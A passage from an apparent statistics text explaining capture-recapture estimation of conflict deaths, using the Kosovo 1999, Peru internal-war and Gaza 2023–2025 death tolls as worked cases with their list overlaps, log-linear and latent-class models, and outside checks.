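Investigators who count the dead after a war usually work with lists that other people compiled for other purposes, whereas biologists choose where and when to sample. Closure holds because the deaths are in the past, but the lists may depend on one another in ways that nobody planned or recorded. The killings in Kosovo in the spring of 1999 are a well-documented example.

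In 1999 Kosovo was a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, and most of its people were Albanian. Human Rights Watch dates the start of the campaign against Albanian civilians to 20 March, when international monitors withdrew, four days before NATO's air war began. NATO troops entered the province on 12 June. *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo, March–June 1999* (Ball, Betts and colleagues, 2002), written for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), estimated how many Kosovar Albanians were killed between 20 March and 22 June, and when.

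### Four lists of the dead

The team had four lists. One came from forensic teams working for the tribunal, which had exhumed 4,211 bodies and identified 45% of them. The other three came from interviews by the American Bar Association (ABA) and its partners, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and Human Rights Watch (HRW).

| List | Interviews | Named reports | Different people named |
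|---|---|---|---|
| Exhumations | – | 2,155 | 1,910 |
| ABA | 1,674 | 2,800 | 1,528 |
| OSCE | 1,837 | 3,648 | 1,786 |
| HRW | 337 | 966 | 685 |

The OSCE interviewed only refugees who had left Kosovo, mostly in camps in Albania and Macedonia. The ABA also interviewed refugees, some of them at a military base in New Jersey, but conducted 38% of its interviews in Kosovo after the Yugoslav forces had left. Human Rights Watch conducted 60% of its interviews in Kosovo, where it chose people who knew about particular abuses.

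Witnesses also described some 52,000 deaths without naming the victims, such as ten bodies seen by a road, and many of these deaths were described several times. The team could not match such reports reliably enough to use them in the model, but did use them to set a minimum number of deaths. For each place and time, they counted only the number of unnamed victims in excess of the named ones. This added at least 2,755 people to the named victims.

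### Matching the names

The 9,569 named reports contained many duplicates, both within lists and between them. Interviewers who did not speak Albanian had often written names by ear, so Hyseni might also appear as Iseni, and Krasniqi as Krasniki. Coders sorted the records by place, surname and first name in turn, which brought different spellings of the same name close together. They treated two records with similar names as the same person if the places of death were in the same or adjoining municipalities and the ages differed by less than 20 years. A larger age gap suggested two relatives with the same name.

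At least two coders independently compared each pair of lists. They agreed on 94% of 18,462 decisions, but on only about 80% of those involving the ABA interviews from outside Kosovo. One of the report's authors settled every disagreement. In a final review, the team found 97 matches that their rules should have caught earlier, an error rate of less than 2%. The team leaned towards accepting doubtful matches, which tends to make the estimate too low.

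The result was 4,400 named victims. Each number in the table below is a count of people with one inclusion pattern.

| | ABA and exhumations | ABA, not exhumations | Exhumations, not ABA | Neither ABA nor exhumations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRW and OSCE | 27 | 32 | 42 | 123 |
| HRW, not OSCE | 18 | 31 | 106 | 306 |
| OSCE, not HRW | 181 | 217 | 228 | 936 |
| Neither HRW nor OSCE | 177 | 845 | 1,131 | unknown |

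The eight cells for each list sum to its published size, so the cells are labelled correctly. The bottom-right cell is the dark figure. Almost three quarters of the named victims (3,218) are on only one list, and 27 are on all four.

### Six pairs, six answers

Four lists make six pairs, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimator gives a total for each.

| Pair of lists | People on both | Estimated total |
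|---|---|---|
| OSCE and HRW | 224 | 5,462 |
| ABA and OSCE | 457 | 5,972 |
| Exhumations and HRW | 193 | 6,779 |
| Exhumations and OSCE | 478 | 7,137 |
| ABA and exhumations | 403 | 7,242 |
| ABA and HRW | 108 | 9,691 |

Ball and colleagues published values that differ from these by up to three. They counted each victim with no date of death partly under each of three possible dates, which produced fractional counts that they rounded in the published table.

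The highest estimate is 77% above the lowest. Even the smallest overlap, 108 people, implies a standard error of only about 10%, so chance cannot explain the gap. Four of the six estimates are below the team's minimum of 7,155, the sum of 4,400 named and 2,755 unnamed victims. Low estimates are to be expected if several organisations tended to record the same deaths.

The overlaps among the lists show which pairs are dependent. Of the 1,528 people on the ABA list, 457 are also on the OSCE list and 108 are also on the HRW list. If the OSCE and HRW lists were independent within this group, about 32 people would be on both, but 59 are. Among people on the OSCE list, 57 would be on both the ABA and HRW lists if those two were independent, which is close to the actual 59. The dependence therefore differs from pair to pair, and a single correction for all six pairs would not work.

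### A model with room for dependence

The log-linear model gives each pair of lists its own correction. It describes the expected number of people with each inclusion pattern, written λ, through its logarithm:

log λ = μ + list effects + interactions.

The model adds a list's effect only for people on that list, and an interaction only for people on all the lists it connects. For people on no list, only μ remains, so their expected number is exp(μ), which is the model's estimate of the dark figure.

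With two lists, A and B, the four patterns are

- neither list: log λ = μ
- A only: log λ = μ + α
- B only: log λ = μ + β
- both lists: log λ = μ + α + β + γ

where γ is the interaction. Adding the second and third lines and subtracting the fourth leaves μ − γ, so

dark figure = exp(γ) × (A only) × (B only) / (both).

If γ is zero, the lists are independent and the formula gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In the first example, when the shelter referred its guests to the clinic, that estimate put the dark figure at 140 × 90 / 60 = 210, but the true figure was 710. Correcting the error requires exp(γ) = 710 / 210, or about 3.4, which means that the odds of being in the clinic's file were about 3.4 times as high for people on the shelter's register as for everyone else.

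A positive interaction between two lists means that victims on one list were more likely than other victims to be on the second. Two organisations may have interviewed in the same refugee camps, or a massacre may have been so well known that survivors described it to both. Allowing for the interaction raises the estimate. A negative interaction means that victims on one list were less likely to be on the other, and allowing for it lowers the estimate. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Ball now works, gives an example of both. Families who report a killing to an independent organisation may avoid the state's investigators but speak to their church. The overlap between the organisation's list and the state's is then smaller than it would be if the lists were independent, and the overlap with the church's list is larger.

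With more than two lists, the model can also include interactions among three or more of them. A three-list interaction allows the dependence between two lists to differ between people who are on a third list and people who are not.

### Why one interaction has to be absent

For four lists, the complete model has one μ, four list effects, six interactions between pairs, four among three lists and one among all four. That makes 16 unknowns, but the table has only 15 counts. The table is one count short for any number of lists. Two lists give three counts for four unknowns, and three lists give seven for eight. The investigator therefore has to fix at least one term without evidence, and usually sets the interaction among all the lists to zero, which is the identifying assumption of the log-linear model.

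If the model for the Kosovo data sets only the four-list interaction to zero, the dark figure is the product of the eight counts for people on one or three lists, divided by the product of the seven counts for people on two or four lists. This gives a dark figure of about 12,540 and a total of about 16,940. Ball and colleagues print 12,565 as the total for this model, but that appears to be the dark figure alone. If the exponential of the four-list interaction were one half instead of one, the dark figure would fall to about 6,270, and the model would still reproduce all 15 counts exactly.

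With several lists, it is also harder to predict the direction of an error than with two. In *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012) point out that the known effects of dependence and heterogeneity do not carry over clearly to studies with more than three lists.

### The estimate of 10,356

In practice, the complete model also treats every chance fluctuation in a small cell as real. Ball and colleagues therefore looked for a simpler model that still fitted the counts. Nine of the 113 candidates passed a standard test of fit, and their estimates ranged from 9,824 to 22,923 killings. The researchers rejected five of the nine for fitting suspiciously closely and chose the model with the best balance of fit and simplicity from the other four. It gave an estimate of 10,356 killings, with a 95% interval of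 9,002 to 12,122.

The chosen model has an interaction for every pair of lists except ABA and Human Rights Watch, and one three-list interaction, among the ABA, OSCE and exhumation lists. Its estimate depends on a single quantity, the share recorded by Human Rights Watch among victims missing from those three lists.

Human Rights Watch recorded 306 people who are on none of the other lists. If it reached 10% of such victims, for example, there were 3,060 of them in all. The investigator has to infer the true share from the victims on at least one of the other lists:

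| Victims on | Number | Also on the HRW list |
|---|---|---|
| ABA only | 876 | 3.5% |
| Exhumations, not OSCE | 1,432 | 8.7% |
| OSCE, not exhumations | 1,308 | 11.9% |
| Exhumations and OSCE | 478 | 14.4% |

The model assumes that, among people with the same status on the other two lists, being on the ABA list does not change the chance of being on the HRW list. Human Rights Watch recorded 3.5% of the 876 people in the first row, so it should also have recorded about 3.5% of the victims missing from the ABA list and the other two. That implies about 8,650 such victims, of whom 8,341 are on no list, and a total of 12,741. One of the nine fitting models gives exactly this figure.

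The chosen model raises the 3.5% share to 4.9% because it assumes that being on the exhumation list multiplies the odds of being on the HRW list by the same factor whether or not a victim is on the OSCE list. In the table, the factor is about 2.6 for people off the OSCE list and 1.3 for people on it, and the model estimates about 1.7 for both. A share of 4.9% implies that about 6,260 victims are on none of the other three lists. Subtracting the 306 of them on the HRW list leaves 5,956 on no list.

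The difference between 3.5% and 4.9% thus changes the estimate by about 2,400 deaths, and the lower share is based on only 31 people. The chosen model also fits the data poorly. If the model were correct, a mismatch this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the team's limit of 5%. The published interval assumes that the model is correct, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

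| Assumption about the four lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| All lists are independent | about 7,400 |
| The model chosen in 2002 | 10,356 |
| The same model without the equal-factor assumption | 12,741 |
| Only the four-list interaction is absent | about 16,940 |

### Unseen groups instead of interactions

Statisticians still use the Kosovo table to test new methods. Silverman (2020), in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, reprints it with the same assignment to lists. He notes that the lists are highly correlated and that more people appear on three or four lists than in his slavery data. He mostly uses log-linear models that include interactions only between pairs of lists. Such a model would have failed the 2002 test, since all nine models that passed contain at least one three-list interaction.

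The main alternative is a latent-class model, which accounts for the overlaps without interactions. It divides the population into a few groups whose membership nobody recorded. Each group has its own chance of appearing on each list, and the lists are independent within a group. The well-known and reclusive rough sleepers in the earlier example were two such groups. In Kosovo, one group might be people who died in large massacres with many surviving witnesses, and another might be people who died alone in places from which few refugees reached the camps.

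The model uses the 15 counts to estimate each group's size and its members' chances of appearing on each list. With four lists, two groups require ten numbers: the total, the share of the population in one group, and eight chances. Three groups require 15, as many as there are counts. Instead of fixing the number of groups, one can allow for many and estimate from the data how many have a noticeable size. Daniel Manrique-Vallier's software for this approach includes the Kosovo table as an example.

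Latent class models suit populations in which the lists are dependent because people differ in how likely they are to be listed, rather than because organisations refer people to each other. They cannot easily represent a negative interaction between two organisations whose witnesses avoid each other, unless the groups themselves differ in that way. They also need their own identifying assumption, that people on no list belong to the same groups as people on the lists.

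### The killings in court

Ball testified at the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, in March 2002. The prosecution used the estimate mainly as evidence about the timing of the killings. The team had fitted further models to short periods and to four regions to track the killings over time and compare them with the flow of refugees, which they had reconstructed from Albanian border guards' registers.

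Killings and refugee departures rose and fell together. Killings peaked in late March and again in mid-April, and fell almost to zero on 6–7 April and 22–24 April. Refugee departures nearly stopped around the same dates. Violence spread first through the south and west, and later shifted toward the north and east. Ball and colleagues argued that unconnected local events would not produce such a pattern, and that the killings and departures must have had a common cause.

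Ball and his colleagues considered three possible causes of the killings: attacks by the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla force; NATO airstrikes; and a systematic campaign by Yugoslav forces. Milošević argued that NATO or the KLA could have been responsible. Ball testified that the statistics showed neither was possible, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doing a Number on Violators*. The written report more cautiously calls the first two explanations inconsistent with the data and the third consistent with it, and adds that statistics cannot prove a cause. In Dawn's *Calculus of murder in former Yugoslavia* (2002), Ball likewise describes statistics as a means of disproving explanations.

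The evidence that NATO was not responsible is fairly strong. Using the Yugoslav government's own records of airstrikes, the team found that strikes came during or shortly before the peak of the killings in only 3 of 29 municipalities. In 20, they came only after the peak or not at all, and the other six were inconclusive. Bad weather sharply reduced airstrikes on 2–4 April, but killings remained high.

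The same test gave a nearly even split for the KLA, whose attacks came during or shortly before the peak in 11 municipalities and only afterwards or not at all in 12. The team also ran a regression, which measures how far one quantity moves with several others. Neither KLA nor NATO activity had a statistically significant association with killings, but KLA battles were significantly associated with the number of people leaving their homes. Fighting may therefore have driven some refugees out, especially in the north and east early in the campaign.

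The team tested the third explanation less directly because they had no data on Yugoslav troop movements. Their main evidence was that the first steep fall in killings coincided with the ceasefire Yugoslavia declared from the evening of 6 April for Orthodox Easter. They did not identify a similar event for the second fall, in late April.

Errors in the dates could also have distorted the pattern, since some witnesses gave the day they saw a body rather than the day of the killing. When the team moved the dates earlier and then later by plausible amounts, the peaks changed shape, but the main rises and falls remained. Some estimates for short periods were much less reliable than the overall total. For two days in late May in the south, for example, the team estimated more than 200 killings from fewer than 20 documented ones.

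HRDAG's *Kosovo* recounts that Milošević's trial ended without a verdict when he died in prison in March 2006.

### A name-by-name count

The Humanitarian Law Center, a human rights organisation in Belgrade, and its partner in Kosovo later compiled the Kosovo Memory Book, a register of everyone who died or disappeared in connection with the war. In *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (2014), Krüger and Ball report that the register records 13,517 war victims between 1998 and 2000, supported by documents and witness statements. They compared it with ten other databases and found nobody missing who clearly belonged in it. They thought it very unlikely that more than a few tens of deaths remained undocumented.

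Ball was evaluating a register that would also be used to check his own earlier estimate. The argument that the register is complete is itself a form of capture–recapture, because ten lists that add no new names imply that the number of unrecorded deaths is near zero. The four lists that the compilers had not already used are stronger evidence of this. But a death that every organisation missed would not appear in the comparison.

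The Center commissioned a second evaluation from the economist Michael Spagat. In *A Triumph of Remembering*, Spagat (2014) found 9,790 violent deaths in the register between 20 March and 20 June 1999. The estimate of 10,356 is 5.8% higher, and the count is well inside its interval, which is a good result for a method that started from 4,400 names. The two-list estimates of 5,462 to 7,242 were clearly too low, and the estimate of about 16,940 was much too high.

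However, the two figures cover slightly different groups. Ball and colleagues estimated killings of Kosovar Albanians and removed the Serbs they could identify, while the register includes the dead from every side. Over the three years, it lists 1,083 Yugoslav soldiers and Serbian police. If all of them had died within these three months, removing them would leave 8,707 deaths, just below the interval. Some died at other times, so fewer than 1,083 soldiers and police would need to be removed, but removing Serb civilians as well would lower the count further.

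The agreement is also weaker within Kosovo than for the total:

| Region | Memory Book | 2002 estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,138 | 3,925 | +25% |
| South | 1,171 | 1,606 | +37% |
| East | 1,501 | 1,827 | +22% |
| West | 3,662 | 3,188 | −13% |

The regional estimates come from separate models and add up to slightly more than 10,356. Three are too high and one is too low, so some of the errors cancel in the total.

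False reports may explain part of the excess. The Memory Book's compilers rejected 3,258 reported deaths, including those of more than 1,300 people who turned out to be alive. Spagat notes that such records add more than their own number to an estimate, because they also raise the estimated number of deaths missing from every list. In the model chosen in 2002, each false name that appeared only on the HRW list would have added about 20 deaths to the total.

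A household survey by Paul Spiegel and Peter Salama provides another check that does not depend on overlapping lists. Interviewers asked a random sample of families about relatives who had died, and the researchers applied the death rate to the whole population. They estimated 12,010 violent deaths over a longer period, for which the register has 12,965. The survey's interval of 5,500 to 18,300 is too wide to reveal an error of a few thousand deaths, but the result makes a very large error less likely.

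The differences over time are more relevant to the argument in court. Spagat found that the 2002 estimates are consistently higher than the register early in the three months and lower towards the end, and that this pattern is too persistent to be chance. He thinks the most likely cause is a fault in one or more of the four original lists.

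## War deaths in Peru and Gaza

Researchers could eventually compare the Kosovo estimate with a register of names. Peru has no register that complete, and researchers have disputed both how many people died in its internal war and who killed most of them. Gaza has no complete register either, but a household survey provides a check that does not depend on overlapping lists.

### Three lists of Peru's dead

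Shining Path, a small Maoist party, began its armed struggle against the Peruvian state in May 1980 in Ayacucho, a poor department in the Andes. Most of the reported deaths date from 1982 to 1993. A Truth and Reconciliation Commission took 16,886 testimonies and published its findings in August 2003. Earlier death tolls, drawn from sources such as news reports and police records, ranged from about 23,000 to 35,000. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), a study for the commission, estimated 69,280 deaths, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,552.

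They matched six databases. The largest was the commission's own, another came from the national ombudsman's office, and the rest came from the Red Cross and three Peruvian organisations. The team used only records with a forename and both surnames, and standardised the spelling of names in Quechua and other indigenous languages. Two groups matched the same records separately and agreed on 94% of their decisions. With six lists there would have been 63 inclusion patterns to count, most of them nearly empty in any one region, so the team merged the four smallest databases into one. That left three lists naming 24,692 different people:

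| On which lists | Killed by the state | Killed by Shining Path | Others and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,184 | 23 | 7 |
| Commission and ombudsman | 554 | 59 | 10 |
| Commission and organisations | 627 | 105 | 34 |
| Ombudsman and organisations | 1,140 | 2 | 76 |
| Commission only | 3,888 | 8,768 | 3,138 |
| Ombudsman only | 1,639 | 35 | 49 |
| Organisations only | 2,532 | 251 | 571 |
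| Total | 11,564 | 9,243 | 3,885 |

About 95% of the known victims of Shining Path appear only on the commission's list, compared with 34% of the known victims of the state. The ombudsman and the human rights organisations had concentrated on abuses by the state, which had signed agreements obliging it to respect human rights, while the commission investigated every armed group.

The state is responsible for more of the named deaths than Shining Path, but Shining Path is responsible for more deaths in the estimates. Ball and colleagues attributed 31,331 deaths to Shining Path (24,823 to 37,840), 20,458 to the state (17,023 to 23,893) and 15,967 to others. They calculated the national total separately, so these figures do not add up to it exactly.

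### Estimating Shining Path's victims by subtraction

The table provides very little information for directly estimating the number of Shining Path's victims, because only two of them are on both the ombudsman's and the organisations' lists but not the commission's. If the log-linear model leaves out only the three-list interaction, the national counts imply that about 143,000 victims are on none of the lists. That estimate would be halved if there were four people in the group instead of two. Merging the ombudsman's and organisations' lists and comparing the result with the commission's gives an estimated total of only about 22,700 victims.

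Ball and colleagues therefore estimated the number of Shining Path's victims indirectly. They divided Peru into 59 regions, because the chance of a death being listed varied greatly from place to place. In each region they estimated the number of victims of the state and Shining Path together, then of the state alone, and attributed the difference to Shining Path. For each estimate they chose among seven log-linear models, much as in the Kosovo study.

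The weak point is the joint estimate, which treats two very different groups of victims as one population. The national counts, with the ombudsman's and organisations' lists merged, show what can go wrong:

| Killed by | On the commission's list | On the other lists | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 6,253 | 7,676 | 2,365 | 20,295 |
| Shining Path | 8,955 | 475 | 187 | 22,747 |
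| Either | 15,208 | 8,151 | 2,552 | 48,574 |

Subtracting the first estimate from the last gives 28,279 victims of Shining Path, about 5,500 more than the direct estimate from the same data and estimator. The difference is due to heterogeneity. Among people on the commission's list, 38% of the state's victims are also on another list, compared with 2% of Shining Path's. Among people on the other lists, the commission recorded 31% of the state's victims and 39% of Shining Path's. Shining Path's victims were therefore easier for the commission to find than the state's, but harder for everyone else to find, and as with the rough sleepers, this pushes a two-list estimate up. Subtraction assigns all of the excess to Shining Path, because the state's victims are estimated separately.

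The commission modeled each region separately and allowed for interactions between lists, which should have removed some of this error. However, nobody could test how much was removed, because there were only three lists.

The study included one outside check on its total. For Ayacucho, the team projected the 1981 census forward to 1993, allowing for births, ordinary deaths and migration, and compared the result with the population counted in the 1993 census. The shortfall was larger than the 26,259 deaths they had estimated for the department. This makes a large total more believable, but the comparison depends on the migration estimate and does not show who did the killing.

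### Rendon's nine regions

In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon rejected the subtraction method. He estimated Shining Path's victims directly in the nine regions where the lists overlapped enough, and extrapolated from those to the rest of the country. He estimated that there were about 48,000 deaths in all and that the state was responsible for more of them than Shining Path was. His main estimate for Shining Path was 18,341 deaths, which includes a share of those with no recorded perpetrator. Without that share, it was 15,089.

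Both methods assume no three-list interaction, so that assumption does not explain the gap between their estimates. They differ in how they treat the 50 regions where few of Shining Path's victims appear on more than one list. The commission's method assumes that a model fitted to a mixture of victims gives the right total for the mixture, while Rendon's assumes that the nine regions with enough overlap are representative of the other 50.

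Two of the commission's original analysts, Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), replied that the nine regions are bound to give low estimates, because a region qualifies by having a large overlap between lists, and a large overlap produces a small estimate. Suppose that many regions each have 300 victims, and that in each region one list has 60 names and the other has five, so that the lists share one name on average. If they share none, no estimate is possible and the region is excluded. If they share one, the estimate is 300, which is correct. If they share two or three, the estimate is 150 or 100, so none of the remaining regions gives an estimate above the true number.

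Rendon answered that his nine regions contain 44% of the recorded victims and cover five of the country's seven main areas. He added that his estimates for the other regions were larger than for those nine. These points show that the nine regions are important, but they do not correct for how the regions were selected, because the extrapolation starts from estimates that may already be too low.

Manrique-Vallier and Ball also had new evidence, a list of 20,468 victims that Peru's women's ministry had compiled between 2001 and 2006. They matched it to the commission's data and found 17,687 known victims of Shining Path, more than Rendon's estimate of 15,089 for known and unknown victims together. In one of the nine regions, he had estimated 692 victims, but 1,183 were already known.

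Manrique-Vallier and Ball also tested Rendon's method in a way that did not depend on the ministry's list. They used the district of Chungui, where a local organisation had recorded many of Shining Path's victims. Leaving out that organisation's list and applying the method to the others, they estimated 206 victims, with an interval of 204 to 208. The commission's data already contained 422 victims there.

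Rendon instead compared the 17,687 with his main figure of 18,341 and found no contradiction. But his figure includes deaths with no recorded perpetrator, and the 17,687 does not. To make the figures comparable, HRDAG's follow-up post *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* shares out the unattributed deaths in the same way, which brings the known victims of Shining Path to 19,636. The post concludes that an estimate of 18,341 cannot be correct.

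That is true of the estimate but not of its whole interval, which runs from 15,637 to 21,045. At the upper end, about 1,400 victims would be unrecorded. The overlap between the lists makes even that total hard to believe. On HRDAG's figures, the 2003 data contain 10,634 of Shining Path's victims and the ministry's list contains 13,342. If there had been only 21,045 victims in total, two independent lists of these sizes would share about 6,740 people, but these share 4,340. The two-list estimate is 32,691. HRDAG warns against relying on it because the lists are not independent, and offers it only as an indication of scale.

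Rendon's criticism of the subtraction method is stronger than his alternative. Subtracting one fitted model from another can imply a negative number of victims with a particular inclusion pattern, and he found this in 26 of the 58 regions he examined. When he considered the Shining Path figures separately, only one region met the commission's standards of fit.

Manrique-Vallier and Ball defended the commission's subtraction method by simulation rather than by its fit. In data modelled on one region, subtraction had a smaller average squared error than Rendon's method if the true number of victims was more than about 15% above the number now known. Rendon's method did better if the true number was lower. Rendon called this defence circular, because it supports subtraction only for someone who already believes that the total is large. The objection is fair as far as the simulation goes, so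 the case for a large total has to come from the ministry's list.

### Adding a seventh list

That list made a direct estimate for Shining Path possible. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, combined all seven databases, which list 34,962 people by name. They extended a latent-class model to handle 3,173 deaths with no recorded perpetrator, assigning each death a probability of belonging to each perpetrator group. In 2003 these deaths had gone into the "others" category, which partly explains why it was so large.

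| Killed by | 2003 estimate | 2019, conservative | 2019, diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shining Path | 31,331 | 33,736 | 34,267 |
| The state | 20,458 | 22,331 | 29,391 |
| Others | 15,967 | 2,099 | 2,232 |
| Total | 69,280 | 58,234 | 65,958 |

The direct estimates for Shining Path are slightly higher than the commission's indirect estimate and almost twice Rendon's. So the subtraction does not seem to have inflated the commission's figure, although errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The confirmation is only partly independent, since all three researchers had worked on the 2003 study and most of the lists are the same.

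The two 2019 columns use the same data and model. They differ only in the prior, which is what the analyst assumes, before looking at the data, about a victim's chance of being on a list. The diffuse prior treats every chance between zero and one as equally likely in nearly all regions. The conservative prior favours higher chances, with an average of two thirds in most regions. Where the lists share few names, the data provide little information about these chances, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

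The choice of prior changes the total by 7,724 deaths, nearly all of them in the estimate of killings by the state. The 95% intervals, 56,741 to 61,289 and 61,462 to 75,387, do not overlap, so each greatly understates the uncertainty. The finding that Shining Path killed more people than the state is less sensitive to the prior, with a probability close to 100% under the conservative prior and about 90% under the diffuse one.

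Dividing the country into regions changed the estimates even more than the choice of prior did. An early version without regions gave a total of 80,562 deaths, with 33,840 attributed to the state. Dividing Peru into 12 regions reduced the state's figure to 17,621. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues then split five of the regions further because models gave conflicting estimates for them. Since a researcher could choose boundaries that produce a preferred answer, two of the three researchers ran the calculations and did not show the results to the third, who drew the boundaries from what he knew of the war.

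### Three lists of Gaza's dead

In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025) applied the method during the war, whereas investigators in Peru counted deaths years afterwards. They used 22,347 names from the Palestinian Ministry of Health's hospital records, 7,581 from the ministry's online survey and 3,190 from obituaries on social media. Together, the lists contain 29,271 different people.

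A capture–recapture study estimated that 64,260 people died from traumatic injury in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. Gaza's Ministry of Health had reported 37,877 deaths, which is 41% below the estimate. The estimate is therefore 70% higher than the official count, not 41% higher as some press reports said.

The ministry's shortfall is also smaller than the dark figure, the estimated total of about 35,000 people on none of the three lists. This is because the official count includes unidentified bodies, which cannot be matched to a name. If the official count has no duplicates, at least 8,600 of the people in it are on none of the lists.

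As in Kosovo, different pairs of lists give very different totals:

| Pair of lists | People on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and online survey | 2,126 | about 79,700 |
| Hospitals and obituaries | 1,370 | about 52,000 |
| Online survey and obituaries | 548 | about 44,100 |

The first figure is probably too high. Families may have used the online survey mainly to report deaths that the hospitals had missed, which would make the overlap between those two lists unusually small. The obituaries provide a way to measure this, as the soup kitchen's list did for the shelter and the clinic. Among the 3,190 people with obituaries, 1,370 are on the hospital list, 548 are on the online survey and 197 are on both. Those counts would give an estimate of 3,811 people, which is more than the actual 3,190, so the hospital and survey lists overlap less than independent lists would.

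If the same dependence holds among people without obituaries (that is, if there is no three-list interaction), the total is about 64,700. However, people whose families post obituaries may differ from the rest, and this cannot be tested with the lists.

Jamaluddine and colleagues filled in missing ages and other details, fitted several log-linear models with different interactions, and averaged the results. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, point out that the confidence intervals of the plausible models together run from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. The models' central estimates lie closer together than these outer limits.

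They also object that two of the three lists came from the ministry, which limits the study's value as an independent test of the ministry's figures. Interaction terms do not correct for false records, which would have a large effect here. In the simple model that gives 64,700, each false name only on the online survey would add about eight deaths to the total, and each one only on the hospital list would add about three.

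### Using the victims' age, sex and month of death

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) reanalysed the same three lists in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*. They assume that the three-list interaction is absent only among people of the same sex and age group who died in the same month. Within each group, any two lists may still depend on each other.

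Splitting the data by two sexes, five age groups and nine months would give 90 groups, many of them too small for a separate estimate. The researchers instead used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict how likely a listed person with given characteristics is to have each inclusion pattern. From these predictions they calculated the chance that someone with those characteristics is on at least one list. Each listed person then counts as one divided by that chance, so a person with a chance of 0.5 counts as two people. Adding these numbers for everyone on the lists gives the estimated total.

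Of the 982 people whose records lack an age or a month of death, 979 appear only in obituaries, and they make up two thirds of the obituary-only group. Jamaluddine and colleagues filled these gaps with predicted values before fitting their models. The reanalysis in effect gives more weight to similar people with complete records, so each of the 490 complete records in the obituary-only group counts for about three. This works if, among people of the same sex on the same lists, the missing ages and months are distributed like the recorded ones. That assumption is plausible if the gaps depend on how the websites recorded deaths and not on who died.

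The method is called doubly robust because it limits the effect of errors in the predictions. Putting the random forests' output directly into the formula would carry those errors into the total, so the researchers add a correction, calculated from the data, that removes the main part of them and leaves only products of two errors. Two errors of 10%, for example, have a product of only 1%. The method still assumes that there is no three-list interaction, and if there is one, the result would be biased however good the predictions were.

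The correction lowers the estimate from 65,294 deaths to 59,441, with a 95% interval of 50,708 to 68,173. The corrected estimate is 7.5% lower than the original estimate and well inside the original's interval. Most of the reduction comes from the correction. Accounting for age, sex and month makes little difference on its own, since the simple model without them gives 64,700.

The new interval is about a quarter narrower than the original, partly because it takes one assumption as given. Dulce Rubio and colleagues criticise the original study for averaging models with different interactions, since at most one of them can be right. That is a reasonable objection to averaging, but the models did disagree, and the new interval does not reflect that disagreement.

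In simulations with a true population of 5,000 and most characteristics missing, filling in the missing characteristics before estimating the population produced errors of more than 800, compared with about 100 for the new method. Only about 3% of the Gaza records were incomplete, so the new method's advantage there is probably much smaller.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues estimate 57% more deaths than the official count, which puts the count 36% below their estimate. However, they write that deaths exceed the official figure by about 26%, which is close to the gap between the count and the lower end of their interval.

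### A household survey as an outside check

Michael Spagat, who had earlier evaluated the Kosovo Memory Book, and his colleagues estimated the death toll in Gaza without any lists of the dead. They worked with a Palestinian survey organisation that surveyed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers asked one person in each household to name everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each of them. Listing the members first made it harder to add dead relatives from other households. Only 58 of the 2,058 eligible households refused.

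Fighting and Israeli restrictions kept the teams out of North Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah. They worked in the other two governorates, Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, at 200 sampling points in residential areas, shelters and tent camps. In the shelters and camps, they interviewed only households that had fled the three areas the teams could not enter, so that the sample covered all five governorates.

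The households had 9,729 members before the war, and respondents reported that 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population by age, sex, place of origin, household size and type of dwelling, and estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025 (95% interval 63,600 to 86,800). The ministry's count for that period was about 49,090, 34.7% below the estimate.

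The survey covers six more months than the lists, so the totals are not comparable. The share of deaths missing from the official count is a better comparison. In the table below, the ranges come from comparing the official count with each end of the 95% interval:

| Study | Deaths up to | Estimate | Official count | Official count is below the estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 64,260 | 37,877 | 41% (32% to 52%) |
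| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 59,441 | 37,877 | 36% (25% to 44%) |
| Spagat and colleagues | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 | 49,090 | 35% (23% to 43%) |

Spagat and colleagues give 39.1% as the shortfall in the original capture–recapture study but don't state the official count they used. That percentage corresponds to an official count of about 39,130, whereas the reported count of 37,877 gives a shortfall of 41%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

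The agreement is good evidence that the ministry was not inflating the toll and that the capture–recapture estimate was roughly the right size. It is less helpful for choosing between 59,441 and 64,260, because the survey's own result changes by more than the difference between them when the analysis changes. Leaving out the interviewing team that recorded the most deaths, 100 of the 393, lowers the survey's estimate to 64,100. Spagat and colleagues found no fault in that team's work, which included heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. Using the sample without weighting raises the estimate to 85,200.

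The survey counted another 12,200 missing people as alive, and it could not include households in which no adult survived. Such families would also have had fewer relatives to fill in the ministry's online survey or post an obituary. If there were many of them, both estimates would be too low for the same reason and could still agree.

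## People who use opioids and other illegal drugs

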